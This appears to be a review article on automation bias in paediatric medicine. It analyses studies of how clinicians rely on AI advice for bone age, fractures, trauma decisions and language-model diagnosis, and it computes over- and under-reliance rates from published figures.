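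Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times* reports that accuracy improved at five of the six centres and fell at the other. Radiologists at that centre were the best readers in the trial, and they changed accurate AI estimates into worse ones more often than those elsewhere. They may have had less to gain from the AI and been more confident in overruling it, even when it was right. But with only six centres, accuracy could easily have fallen at one by chance.

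The trial can't settle this question. The radiologists saw the AI's number before giving any answer of their own, so the two reliance rates can't be calculated.

### Were the junior radiologists in Taipei too trusting?

*Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study in Taiwan designed to measure automation bias directly. Six radiologists each read 200 hand X-rays twice, once with AI and once without, over four periods of four weeks. Two were seniors with over 15 years' experience, two had 6 to 10 years, and two were juniors with less than three. They used a spreadsheet, which in the AI periods showed the AI's estimate and had columns to mark "agree" or "disagree".

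The average error fell from 0.74 years without AI to 0.46 years with it. The estimate made with AI was better by a year or more in 16.8% of readings. The paper reports that 2.3% (28 readings) were worse by a year or more, but its counts for the six individuals add up to 21 (1.8%).

| Radiologist | Error without AI (years) | Error with AI (years) | "Disagree" marks, out of 200 | Readings worse by a year or more |
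|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 65 | 4 |
| Senior 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 65 | 1 |
| Mid-level 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 23 | 12 |
| Mid-level 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 55 | 2 |
| Junior 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 18 | 1 |
| Junior 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 27 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists were more prone to automation bias. Their main evidence is that junior radiologists disagreed with the AI on 45 of their 400 readings, compared with 78 for mid-level radiologists and 130 for seniors.

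However, agreeing with advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and this AI was seldom far wrong. Used alone, it had an average error of 0.26 years, which was lower than any of the six radiologists achieved with its help. A junior who wanted the best possible score should have copied it every time. Junior 1 disagreed least and finished with the lowest error of the six. Senior 2 disagreed on 65 films and finished with twice the AI's error, so some of those overrides probably made the estimate worse. (Senior 1 disagreed just as often and did much better.)

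The number of readings that got worse by a year or more is closer to a measure of harm, and it gives the opposite result. The two juniors had 2 such readings between them, the seniors had 5, and the mid-level radiologists had 14, of which 12 came from one person. These numbers are too small to show that juniors were safer. Radiologists may also give different answers when they read the same film twice, weeks apart, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the researchers did not measure how consistent each person was.

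Even the "agree" marks are hard to interpret, because Junior 2 must often have marked "agree" and then entered a different number from the AI's. Junior 2 marked only 27 disagreements but had an average error of 0.60 years. If Junior 2 had copied the AI's number on the other 173 films, the 27 overrides would have to be wrong by at least two and a half years on average to produce that error. The reported spread of Junior 2's errors is too narrow for that.

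The AI may also look better than it is. A senior paediatric radiologist and a senior paediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in hormones and growth) supplied the answers for the Taiwanese images used to train it, and a pair with the same specialties set the reference answers for the test. The algorithm could have learned those experts' habits, including their mistakes. If a senior radiologist in Taipei read an X-ray correctly but disagreed with both the AI and the two experts, the reading would have counted as wrong. Rubin had raised the problem more generally in his 2021 editorial, arguing that developers were training algorithms to predict what radiologists would say, not to find the most correct answer.

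The pattern of disagreement by age is also ambiguous. Of the 253 disagreements, 147 involved children aged 8 or under, and 79 of those involved children aged 3 or under. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which radiologists said they felt less confident about bone age in young children. The Taipei radiologists therefore overrode the AI most often at the ages where radiologists tend to be least confident. They might have judged poorly, or the AI might have been less reliable for small hands. The paper does not report the AI's error at each age, which is needed to tell which explanation is right.

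The junior clinicians in Taipei deferred to the AI more, but the study does not show that they deferred too much, because the researchers planted no wrong advice and the AI's own mistakes were mostly small.

Chang and colleagues argue that a radiologist should be involved even if the AI alone estimates bone age better than every radiologist who uses it, because a bone-age model can't detect a subtle fracture or malformation on the same X-ray. There is also evidence that people can improve on an AI's estimate. Radiology Business' *AI-augmented bone age assessment proves accurate, reliable* describes an earlier study of 280 children's X-rays in which a paediatric radiologist with AI did better than the AI alone.

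Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, surveyed 97 European radiologists who used BoneXpert, a program designed to replace the radiologist in estimating bone age. The share who spent more than two minutes on each bone age fell from 86% before their departments installed the program to 21% afterwards. The lead researcher works for the company that makes BoneXpert, and only about a third of the radiologists invited took part. The time saving is believable, since reading times also fell in Eng's trial, but radiologists may finish sooner either because the AI has done the tedious part or because they have stopped checking. Chang and colleagues raise the second possibility but did not measure reading time.

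### Fractures in an emergency department

A doctor checking an X-ray for a fracture usually has to decide yes or no, and missing one can send a child home without a cast. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) tested three junior doctors at the university hospital in Leipzig on 1,672 sets of X-rays from children aged 2 to 17. Two were training in children's surgery and had three and six months' experience of reading children's X-rays. The third was training in radiology and had two years' experience. Despite the paper's title, the doctors were reading past cases, not treating the children. They had no time limit, but they did have each child's history and examination findings.

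For each case, the doctor looked at the X-rays, decided whether there was a fracture and where, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The doctor then saw the output of RBFracture, a commercial program, and answered again, but could not change the first answer.

The doctors and the AI were each right in about 87% of cases when working alone. With the AI's advice, the doctors were right in about 90%. The advice led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. On average, each doctor missed 100 fractures with the AI, down from 129 without it.

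Those percentages are shares of all cases, including the many in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. The paper does not give the two reliance rates, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the doctors would have been wrong at first and received correct advice in about 11% of cases, and been right at first and received wrong advice in another 11%. They would then have accepted about 38% of the AI's corrections and abandoned about 13% of their correct answers that the AI contradicted.

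The doctors' mistakes and the AI's probably overlap, because both beginners and software misread growth plates. That overlap would mean fewer disagreements, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would both be higher. Even so, these doctors lost more right answers through under-reliance than over-reliance, unless the AI was also wrong on more than half of the cases they first got wrong.

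The doctors mostly changed their diagnoses in cases where they had little confidence to begin with. When the AI led a doctor to change a diagnosis, average confidence in the first answer was between 1.4 and 2.1, compared with above 3.2 when a doctor was right. Two of the three doctors also became significantly less confident after switching from a right answer to a wrong one, which might prompt them to call a senior colleague in a real clinic.

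The software also gave clinicians a clue about which advice to doubt, because it puts a question mark beside findings it detects with low confidence. The mark appeared on 90% of its false alarms. Many of these false alarms were in predictable places, such as the growth centre at the outer edge of the foot, which often confuses people too.

The AI was much less useful for one dangerous elbow injury. Ziegner and colleagues tested it separately on three types of subtle fracture that can cause lasting damage, and often lead to lawsuits, if doctors miss them. It found all 25 fractures at the top of the shin bone but only 17 of 25 fractures of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow. A doctor who treats an unmarked elbow X-ray as normal could therefore make an omission error that leaves a child with lasting damage. The researchers tested only the software on these fractures, so we don't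 know how doctors would have responded.

#### From old X-rays to live care

The Leipzig hospital then tried a different AI program in live care (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*). Staff switched the AI on every second day during evening and night shifts from April to September 2025. Junior surgical doctors read the X-rays and treated the children. The next day, at least two senior paediatric radiologists reviewed every case, and the hospital recalled any child whose diagnosis needed correcting.

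The seniors revised 15 of 262 diagnoses made with AI available (5.7%) and 35 of 405 made without it (8.6%). The risk of revision with AI was about two-thirds of the risk without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a modest harm. Corrections that changed a child's treatment were rare (one with AI and eight without). Doctors were just as confident on AI days as on other days. They called a senior about as often, and children spent about as long in the department.

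Deffaa and colleagues do not treat this result as proof of benefit, but they caution that the study was too small to rule out an effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,200 children in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference of this size. They question whether such a trial would be worth the effort in a university hospital, where senior doctors catch most mistakes by the next morning. A trial would be more informative in a small hospital with no paediatric radiologist, which might have more to gain from AI advice.

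The study has other weaknesses. Computer failures kept the AI off on about 16 days, which the researchers counted as days without AI, as their protocol required. Fewer than half of the eligible families took part. The main limitation for research on reliance is that the paper compares days with and without the AI and does not report how often doctors followed or overrode its advice. The AI was right 95.1% of the time, so it would have given only about 13 wrong answers in the 262 cases where it was running, too few to learn much about over-reliance.

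Live studies of this kind are unusual. All 11 studies in the 2025 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* used past cases. Six of them compared the AI directly with human readers.

A larger reader study, FRACTURE, is under way in Britain. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for paediatric fracture detection* (Shelmerdine, Pauling and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan, in which about 40 emergency, orthopaedic and radiology staff read 500 children's X-rays without AI, then read them again with it at least four weeks later. They also choose what they would do next from a list of options, such as discharging the child or asking for a second opinion. Their choices could show whether a changed diagnosis would have changed a child's care. The researchers also plan to examine how the staff respond when the AI labels a finding "indeterminate".

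The readings were due to finish in January 2025, and the researchers had intended to publish by the end of that year. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an artificial intelligence tool for childhood fracture detection on X-rays* (2023), lists no results. Any results will need careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately left out obvious fractures. Easily missed fractures give the AI more chances to help or mislead clinicians than an ordinary shift would.

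### Brittle bones and a weaker AI

In Leipzig, the AI performed about as well as the doctors or better. Another study tested what happens when the AI is worse than the doctors. It involved children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, which affects about 1 in 10,000 people. Bones that have broken and healed many times look unusual, and the software had no special training on them.

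*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) used 336 images from 48 children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The images came from 107 examinations and contained 206 fractures, most of them already healing. Seven radiologists with experience in paediatrics marked the fractures they saw, then repeated the task at least eight weeks later with the AI's marks available.

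Advice from the AI made radiologists more accurate, even though the AI alone was less accurate than they were. Judged by whole examinations, the AI alone was right 74.8% of the time. Radiologists averaged 83.4% without the AI and 90.7% with it.

On average, each radiologist changed the answer on 50 of the 336 images. In 74.6% of those changes, the new answer matched the AI's, and 82.8% of these matching answers were right. When the new answer differed from the AI's, it was right only 47% of the time.

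The average radiologist first gave about 52 wrong answers, then corrected about 31 of them by switching to the AI's answer. The AI was wrong on 60 images, and the average radiologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on about 6 of them. This is good evidence that specialists, at least, rely on AI advice selectively.

Pauling and colleagues attribute the improvement to the AI, which marked fractures sparingly and so restrained radiologists who tended to see too many. That is only part of the explanation, because on the image-level count the AI raised about as many false alarms as the average radiologist (31 compared with 32), yet the radiologists' false alarms fell to about 14 when they used it. The AI's false alarms must have been largely on different images, which gave the radiologists a useful reason to recheck their own findings.

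AI advice looks less helpful when individual fractures are counted, because the average radiologist missed about 47 with AI and about 41 without it. An image with three fractures counts as correct if the radiologist marks any one of them, so the image score can rise even when radiologists miss more fractures. Radiologists often removed a mark after seeing that the AI had not marked the same spot, and 46% of those removals were wrong. The AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures, so the absence of a mark was weak evidence that a bone was intact.

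Marks that radiologists added in agreement with the AI were right 89% of the time. It would therefore be sensible for clinicians using this tool in these children to take its marks seriously but give little weight to the absence of a mark. The extra missed fractures may or may not have mattered clinically. Missing a healing fracture beside two others may not change a child's immediate treatment, but the number of fractures could affect a judgement about how well the child's medicine is working.

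No comparison group read the images twice without AI, so practice or second thoughts may explain some of the gain. The radiologists also knew that researchers were studying them. They were specialists, and Pauling and colleagues suggest that non-specialists might be less willing to overrule the AI when it misses a fracture, which seems likely but remains untested in this group of children.

### Why planted errors produce larger effects

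These paediatric studies relied on naturally occurring errors, the mistakes an AI makes by itself. The best-known study of automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used planted errors, which researchers write in advance and present as the AI's advice. In that study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms, all from adults, into the standard categories that guide the patient's further care.

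A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

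RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists read mammograms correctly less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, though that group had only five people. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the problem.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment in adult medicine, nine readers checked brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while those of very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. This supports Chang and colleagues' suspicion about junior radiologists, which their own results don't establish.

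The drop of 60 percentage points in the mammography experiment can't be compared directly with the 1.5% of diagnoses that the AI made worse in Leipzig, because the drop applies only to cases where the advice is wrong, while the 1.5% is a share of all cases. Suppose inexperienced doctors always lose 60 points of accuracy when an AI is wrong. If it is wrong 30% of the time, as in the main part of the mammography experiment, their overall accuracy is 18 points lower than with an AI that is never wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, as in Leipzig's live study, their overall accuracy is only 3 points lower, and the correct advice in the other 95% of cases may be correcting mistakes.

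The choice of cases also affects how much harm a study finds from wrong AI advice. A real AI tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous images, where many clinicians would fail too. A clinician who would have misread the image anyway loses no accuracy by following the AI. In an experiment, researchers can attach a false suggestion to an image that most radiologists would read correctly, so accuracy can fall much further. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings of mammograms with right and wrong suggestions but had no readings without AI. Some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category by themselves, so we can't attribute the full 60-point difference to over-reliance.

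Sánchez gives further reasons not to apply the mammography figures directly to practice. The system was simulated, its error rate was high, and the experiment began with a run of correct suggestions that built up trust. In routine use, clinicians see mistakes from the start and may learn where to expect them. For example, staff in Leipzig could learn that the software often marks the outer edge of a child's foot. They can also press on the foot to see whether it hurts, which is a better check than any available to someone reading mammograms in an experiment.

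Natural errors may still be hard to catch. They can come from features that resemble a fracture, which may make them more persuasive than a crude planted error. Real errors can also cluster in particular patients, so a tool with a low overall error rate may still be wrong often for one rare disorder, which matters to a clinic that treats it. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026) examined a commercial bone-age tool on 1,516 X-rays to see how its agreement with radiologists varied between groups of diseases. Fatigue and time pressure, which experiments usually leave out, could make over-reliance worse in practice.

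Natural AI errors are so rare that planting errors is still the practical method, and a second study from the Taipei hospital does this with children's X-rays (Syfrah, 2025; NCT07121283). Six radiologists assess 200 hand X-rays with either the real AI output or a randomised version, without being told that some of the output is fake. The study's registry entry, last updated in April 2026, shows no results, although the researchers expected to collect the main data by February.

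The fake advice may have been too easy to spot, which would limit what the trial can show. According to the entry, the researchers randomised the real AI's outputs, which apparently means that one child's X-ray can carry another child's bone age. If the bone ages in the set were spread evenly from 1 to 19 years, a shuffled number would be wrong by about six years on average. Even a junior radiologist should notice a toddler's hand labelled as a teenager's, and may stop trusting the tool after a few such errors. A harder test would shift the real estimate by one or two years, enough to affect a child's care without looking absurd.

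## Do clinicians follow wrong AI advice in simulated paediatric cases?

In the most informative paediatric experiment so far, clinicians almost never gave up a right answer because of wrong AI advice. They also kept most of their wrong answers when the advice was right. The advice came after most had made up their minds, which probably explains both results. Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have found much more over-reliance, but the ones that measured it recruited physicians in general, not paediatricians.

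### Injured children and a countdown clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted wrong advice in simulated cases of trauma resuscitation, the first minutes of hospital care for a badly injured child. The cases came from real records at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms.

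The researchers used statistical risk models to select 28 cases in which the child's need for a blood transfusion or for neurosurgery was uncertain. Two physicians independently judged whether the children in the possible transfusion cases had needed blood. The team dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed and chose 12 of the remaining 24. For neurosurgery, the reference answer was whether the child had received it. This is a weaker standard because surgeons sometimes operate on children who would have recovered without surgery.

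Thirty-five providers from six American health systems took part. Twenty worked in surgery, and 16 of those were residents (doctors in specialist training). The decision results cover 34 of the 35 providers, because one had trouble viewing the videos.

Each case was a video that showed a vital-signs monitor and a countdown clock while a recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The recordings lasted 91 seconds on average. Participants then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

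Three of the 12 cases came with no AI. Three came with a synthesis, a display that gathered the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, but when the voice stopped, it added a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against each treatment. Each participant saw 12 recommendations in total. The researchers controlled these recommendations and made three of them wrong. They put the errors only on close decisions, so the wrong advice was plausible. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

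| | No AI | Synthesis | Synthesis and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 204 | 204 | 408 |
| Right, among answers settled during the recording | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Right, among answers settled after it | 55% | 65% | 68% |

With recommendations, the odds of a right decision (the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones) were 1.80 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). People were right about 56% of the time without AI and about 65% of the time with recommendations. Both scores are low for yes-or-no questions, as expected, because the researchers chose difficult cases. The synthesis alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98).

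It is less certain that the recommendations themselves produced the gain. When Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two AI displays directly, the odds ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14, so the difference could be chance. The first row of percentages adds to the doubt. The two displays worked the same way until the recording ended, yet answers settled before then, without the advice, were right 64% of the time on the display that later gave recommendations and 55% on the other. The 64% is slightly too high because it leaves out people who corrected a mistake after seeing the advice, but including them lowers it only to about 62%. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or to a different mix of cases, which the main analysis adjusted for but these percentages do not. The odds ratio of 1.80 may therefore overstate the effect of the recommendations.

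### Working out the reliance rates

The paper gives the counts needed to calculate both reliance rates. In 134 of the 408 decisions, the participant answered and moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Of the other 274 decisions, participants made 203 with right advice on the screen and 71 with wrong advice.

| Answer before the advice, and what followed | Right advice | Wrong advice |
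|---|---|---|
| Right, and kept | 88 | 29 |
| Right, then changed to wrong | 15 as printed | 2 |
| Wrong, and kept | 51 | 26 |
| Wrong, then changed to right | 15 | 1 |
| None yet, then right | 29 | 6 |
| None yet, then wrong | Not given | 6 |
| Never answered | 2 | 1 |

The figures for right advice add up to 200, not 203, because the text itemises only 66 of the 69 wrong answers. The entry "15 as printed" is also suspicious. It would mean that participants abandoned a right answer 15 times after right advice but only twice after wrong advice. The list for wrong advice includes participants who first answered after seeing the recommendation and got it wrong. The list for right advice has no such item, so the 15 is probably that missing count, though the text alone is not enough to confirm this.

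Neither problem affects the two rates much:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{29}{29+2} = 94\%$$

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{15}{15+51} = 23\%$$

If the three missing decisions were also mistakes that people kept, the second rate would be 22%.

Participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice in only 2 of 31 decisions. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 21%. The real uncertainty is wider still, because one doctor can account for several of the 31 decisions.

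Of the 71 decisions made with wrong advice on the screen, 34 (48%) ended wrong. Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance would give a similarly alarming rate. But in 26 of those 34 decisions, the person had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared. In another six, the person had not yet answered, so nobody knows what they would have chosen alone. In only two did the person clearly change a right answer to a wrong one.

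A late recommendation is most likely to sway the people who had not yet answered. After wrong advice, six of their 12 decisions were right. After right advice, 29 were right and probably 15 were wrong, which would make 66% right. The difference is in the expected direction, but 12 decisions after wrong advice are far too few to establish it.

Participants went wrong more often by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right in 203 of these 274 decisions (74%), while the participants were right in 168 (61%). They could not have known that copying would work better, because the researchers had set the accuracy at 75% without telling them. Still, these results would give a hospital using a tool of that quality more reason to worry about under-reliance than over-reliance.

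### Why late advice did little harm and little good

Participants often decided very early, giving about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before the voice had described any examination. They changed an answer in only 11% of all decisions. By the time a recommendation appeared, most were checking a decision they had already made, so few were still open to influence from the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

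Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation after making a first decision, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. People short of time seem to stick with whatever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. This might also explain some of the conflicting results on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

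If that reading is right, an earlier recommendation in the trauma room would correct more mistakes but also cause more, and it would be less accurate. For example, if a girl arrives after a car crash with a fast pulse, advice in the first 20 seconds could get blood to her bedside sooner, but the software would have to give it before anyone had examined her abdomen. Mastrianni and colleagues call this an accuracy-time trade-off, and their experiment tested only late recommendations. Other researchers have begun to test advice given while a doctor is still thinking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes suggestions that appear while physicians gather information in a spoken consultation, though it is a study of primary care in general.

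Participants' own accounts fit the numbers. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician thought even a wrong recommendation was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see advice that differed from his or her decision, and objected that nobody had explained how the AI was trained. In a design-stage survey of 19 physicians at Children's National, 17 wanted the display to show recommended treatments, but only three wanted it to show how well the model performed. Perhaps doctors don't feel the need for information about a model until it disagrees with them.

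Several participants worried that if they overrode the AI in real life, colleagues would lose trust in them or a lawyer would later use the ignored recommendation against them. A surgical resident wrote that as a junior trainee they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says". Another resident thought overriding the AI would be hard but possible, since doctors already learn to disagree with test results.

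Participants in the experiment answered anonymously and alone, with no team watching and no medical record to defend. In a real resuscitation room, the recommendation might appear on a screen that everyone can see, and a junior doctor would have to override it in front of the team. The 94% could well be lower there. All the participating hospitals were also top-level trauma centres, so the results may not carry over to a small hospital where doctors see few injured children and have less reason to trust their first impression.

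### Language models against paediatricians

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes its answers in ordinary language. Sánchez calls it plausible that such models make automation bias more likely, because fluent prose can sound more certain than is justified, but found no study that tested this directly. Unlike the trauma display, which could only recommend for or against a treatment, a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis nobody had considered and give a long, confident argument for it.

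Most paediatric research on these models has compared their answers with those of clinicians working without them. A study at Hospital Sant Joan de Déu in Barcelona, described in Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave four models 50 real cases, half involving rare diseases, and compared their diagnoses with those of 78 paediatric clinicians. The two best models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put the right diagnosis first in 60% and 59% of cases, against 48.2% for the clinicians. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

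The combined accuracy of 94.3% for clinicians and o1-preview is the figure most likely to mislead readers. The researchers calculated it from cases with extra clinical information. It is a union accuracy, which counts a case as solved if either side had the right diagnosis. Treating it as the accuracy of clinicians using AI means assuming that both reliance rates are 100%, so that whenever the two sides disagree and one is right, somebody picks the right diagnosis. Contemporary Pediatrics presents the figure this way, as the result of using AI "in conjunction with human expertise".

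Suppose a paediatrician alone is right on 85 of 100 cases, and the model is right on 9 of the other 15. Choosing between their answers could then get at most 94 cases right. If she corrects only 23% of her mistakes when the model is right, as the trauma providers did, she gains about two cases and reaches 87. She loses some of that gain each time she gives up a right answer for a wrong one from the model.

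Rare diseases show why the choice would be hard. The best-performing model put the right diagnosis first in 50% of these cases, so a doctor who accepted its first suggestion would be wrong half the time. General paediatricians also have the least experience with these cases to help them judge the suggestion. Clinicians rated one tool's support in rare cases 4.1 out of 5, but this rating measures their opinion of the tool, which had the lowest accuracy of the four.

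In *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*, Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in Turin with 80 cases from a children's emergency department. The doctors could not look anything up. ChatGPT-4o scored 72.5 points out of 80. Experienced paediatric emergency physicians averaged about 61, final-year paediatric residents 64, and final-year residents in general emergency medicine 44.

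ChatGPT-4o was completely wrong in four of the 80 cases. The emergency medicine residents would have gained the most from its advice, but they would probably also have been the least able to spot those four errors. We don't know whether they would have spotted them, because no doctor in the study saw the chatbot's answers.

Two more studies also compare clinicians and AI side by side. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* tested both on childhood rashes. ChatGPT identified 53 of 61 correctly, while the median specialist identified 46 and the median resident 41. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine questions on calculating children's medicines to 101 nurses from paediatric and neonatal departments and to three language models. Dosing would be a good subject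 for a reliance experiment, because a misplaced decimal point in a newborn's dose can kill and a nurse can check the answer with a calculator.

#### A trial that let paediatricians change their answers

A Turkish study came closer to measuring reliance. According to the registry record for NCT07179861, which Syfrah (2025) republishes, about 30 paediatric specialists at a training hospital in Istanbul answered written cases in a single session. The investigators randomised them to two groups, one of which answered each case once. The other group answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and then saw suggestions from five anonymised language models before keeping or changing their answer.

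The study finished in September 2025, and its record, last updated that month, contains no results. The design makes it possible to calculate both reliance rates, because every paediatrician in the second group gave a first answer. The planned outcomes include the change in accuracy, how often people changed their answers, and a "net benefit index", but neither reliance rate. The investigators said they would not share individual responses, because colleagues might recognise one another in such a small group, so readers will learn the rates only if the investigators publish them.

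Showing a doctor five suggestions at once also differs from having her ask one chatbot. If four tools suggest appendicitis and one suggests a twisted ovary, the disagreement gives her a reason to reconsider. But it is quite possible for models trained on similar text to all make the same mistake, which would look to her like a unanimous second opinion. A useful report would separate the cases by how many tools agreed.

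Only about 15 people saw the suggestions, and all were general paediatricians in their first ten years as specialists. The study can't show whether a neonatologist or a paediatrician close to retirement would respond differently.

### What happens when someone plants errors in a chatbot's advice?

The evidence on whether clinicians follow wrong AI advice comes from physicians in general. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate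 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
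| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, an overall loss of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

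As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so some of that loss comes from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. The researchers also didn't record answers before the advice, so the trial can't show how often doctors gave up a right answer and how often they started with a wrong one that went uncorrected. It does show that doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

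Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that doctors can still follow wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped. A later trial by the same team, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests prompts meant to reduce the bias.

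#### The same two rates with a language model

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both reliance rates for 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected far more of their mistakes than the trauma providers did, but they also gave up about a third of the right answers that the model contradicted.

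| | Mistakes corrected after right advice | Right answers kept after wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric trauma display | 22.7% | 93.5% | 116 |
| Language model, all advice | 64.3% | 64.6% | 129 |
| Language model, no citation | 34% | 92% | 126 |
| Language model, with citation | 77% | 35% | 112 |

The last column helps to separate trust from judgement. A doctor who ignored the quality of the advice and switched to the AI's answer in a random 40% of disagreements would correct 40% of her mistakes and keep 60% of her right answers. The two rates would add up to 100 whatever share she switched. A sum above 100 therefore means that people could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

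By that measure, the trauma providers and the physicians using the language model were fairly close. They differed mainly in how willing they were to switch. When the model's advice came without a supporting citation, the physicians behaved much like the trauma providers and rejected most of it, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice came with a citation, they accepted most of it and became somewhat worse at telling right advice from wrong. This comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks, time limits and software, and the physicians were not a paediatric group.

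The total for all advice is higher than for either part, which isn't necessarily an error. The percentages imply that citations accompanied right advice more often than wrong advice, so a physician who trusted cited answers was relying on a partly reliable cue. A reference to "a paediatric guideline" would probably influence a junior doctor at night in the same way, whether or not the guideline applied to a child of that age.

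Doctors can also do better with bad advice than these rates suggest, if they are allowed to use part of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers chose decisions of a kind on which their AI performed poorly. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Those who received a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. The plainer advice also had the better result in the trauma experiment, although the difference between the displays was not significant. Neither experiment offers much support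 for replacing recommendations with neutral information, which researchers often suggest as a way to prevent over-reliance.

### When the chatbot's answer starts with the doctor's

All these experiments treat the advice as a second opinion that the AI formed independently. This is realistic for a trauma display fed by monitors but less so for a chatbot, because doctors often type in what they already suspect.

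Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed each case alone, then again alongside a simulated clinician's reasoning. In one version, the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the right one. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, the right diagnosis then disappeared from their lists in an extra 5.4% of runs on average.

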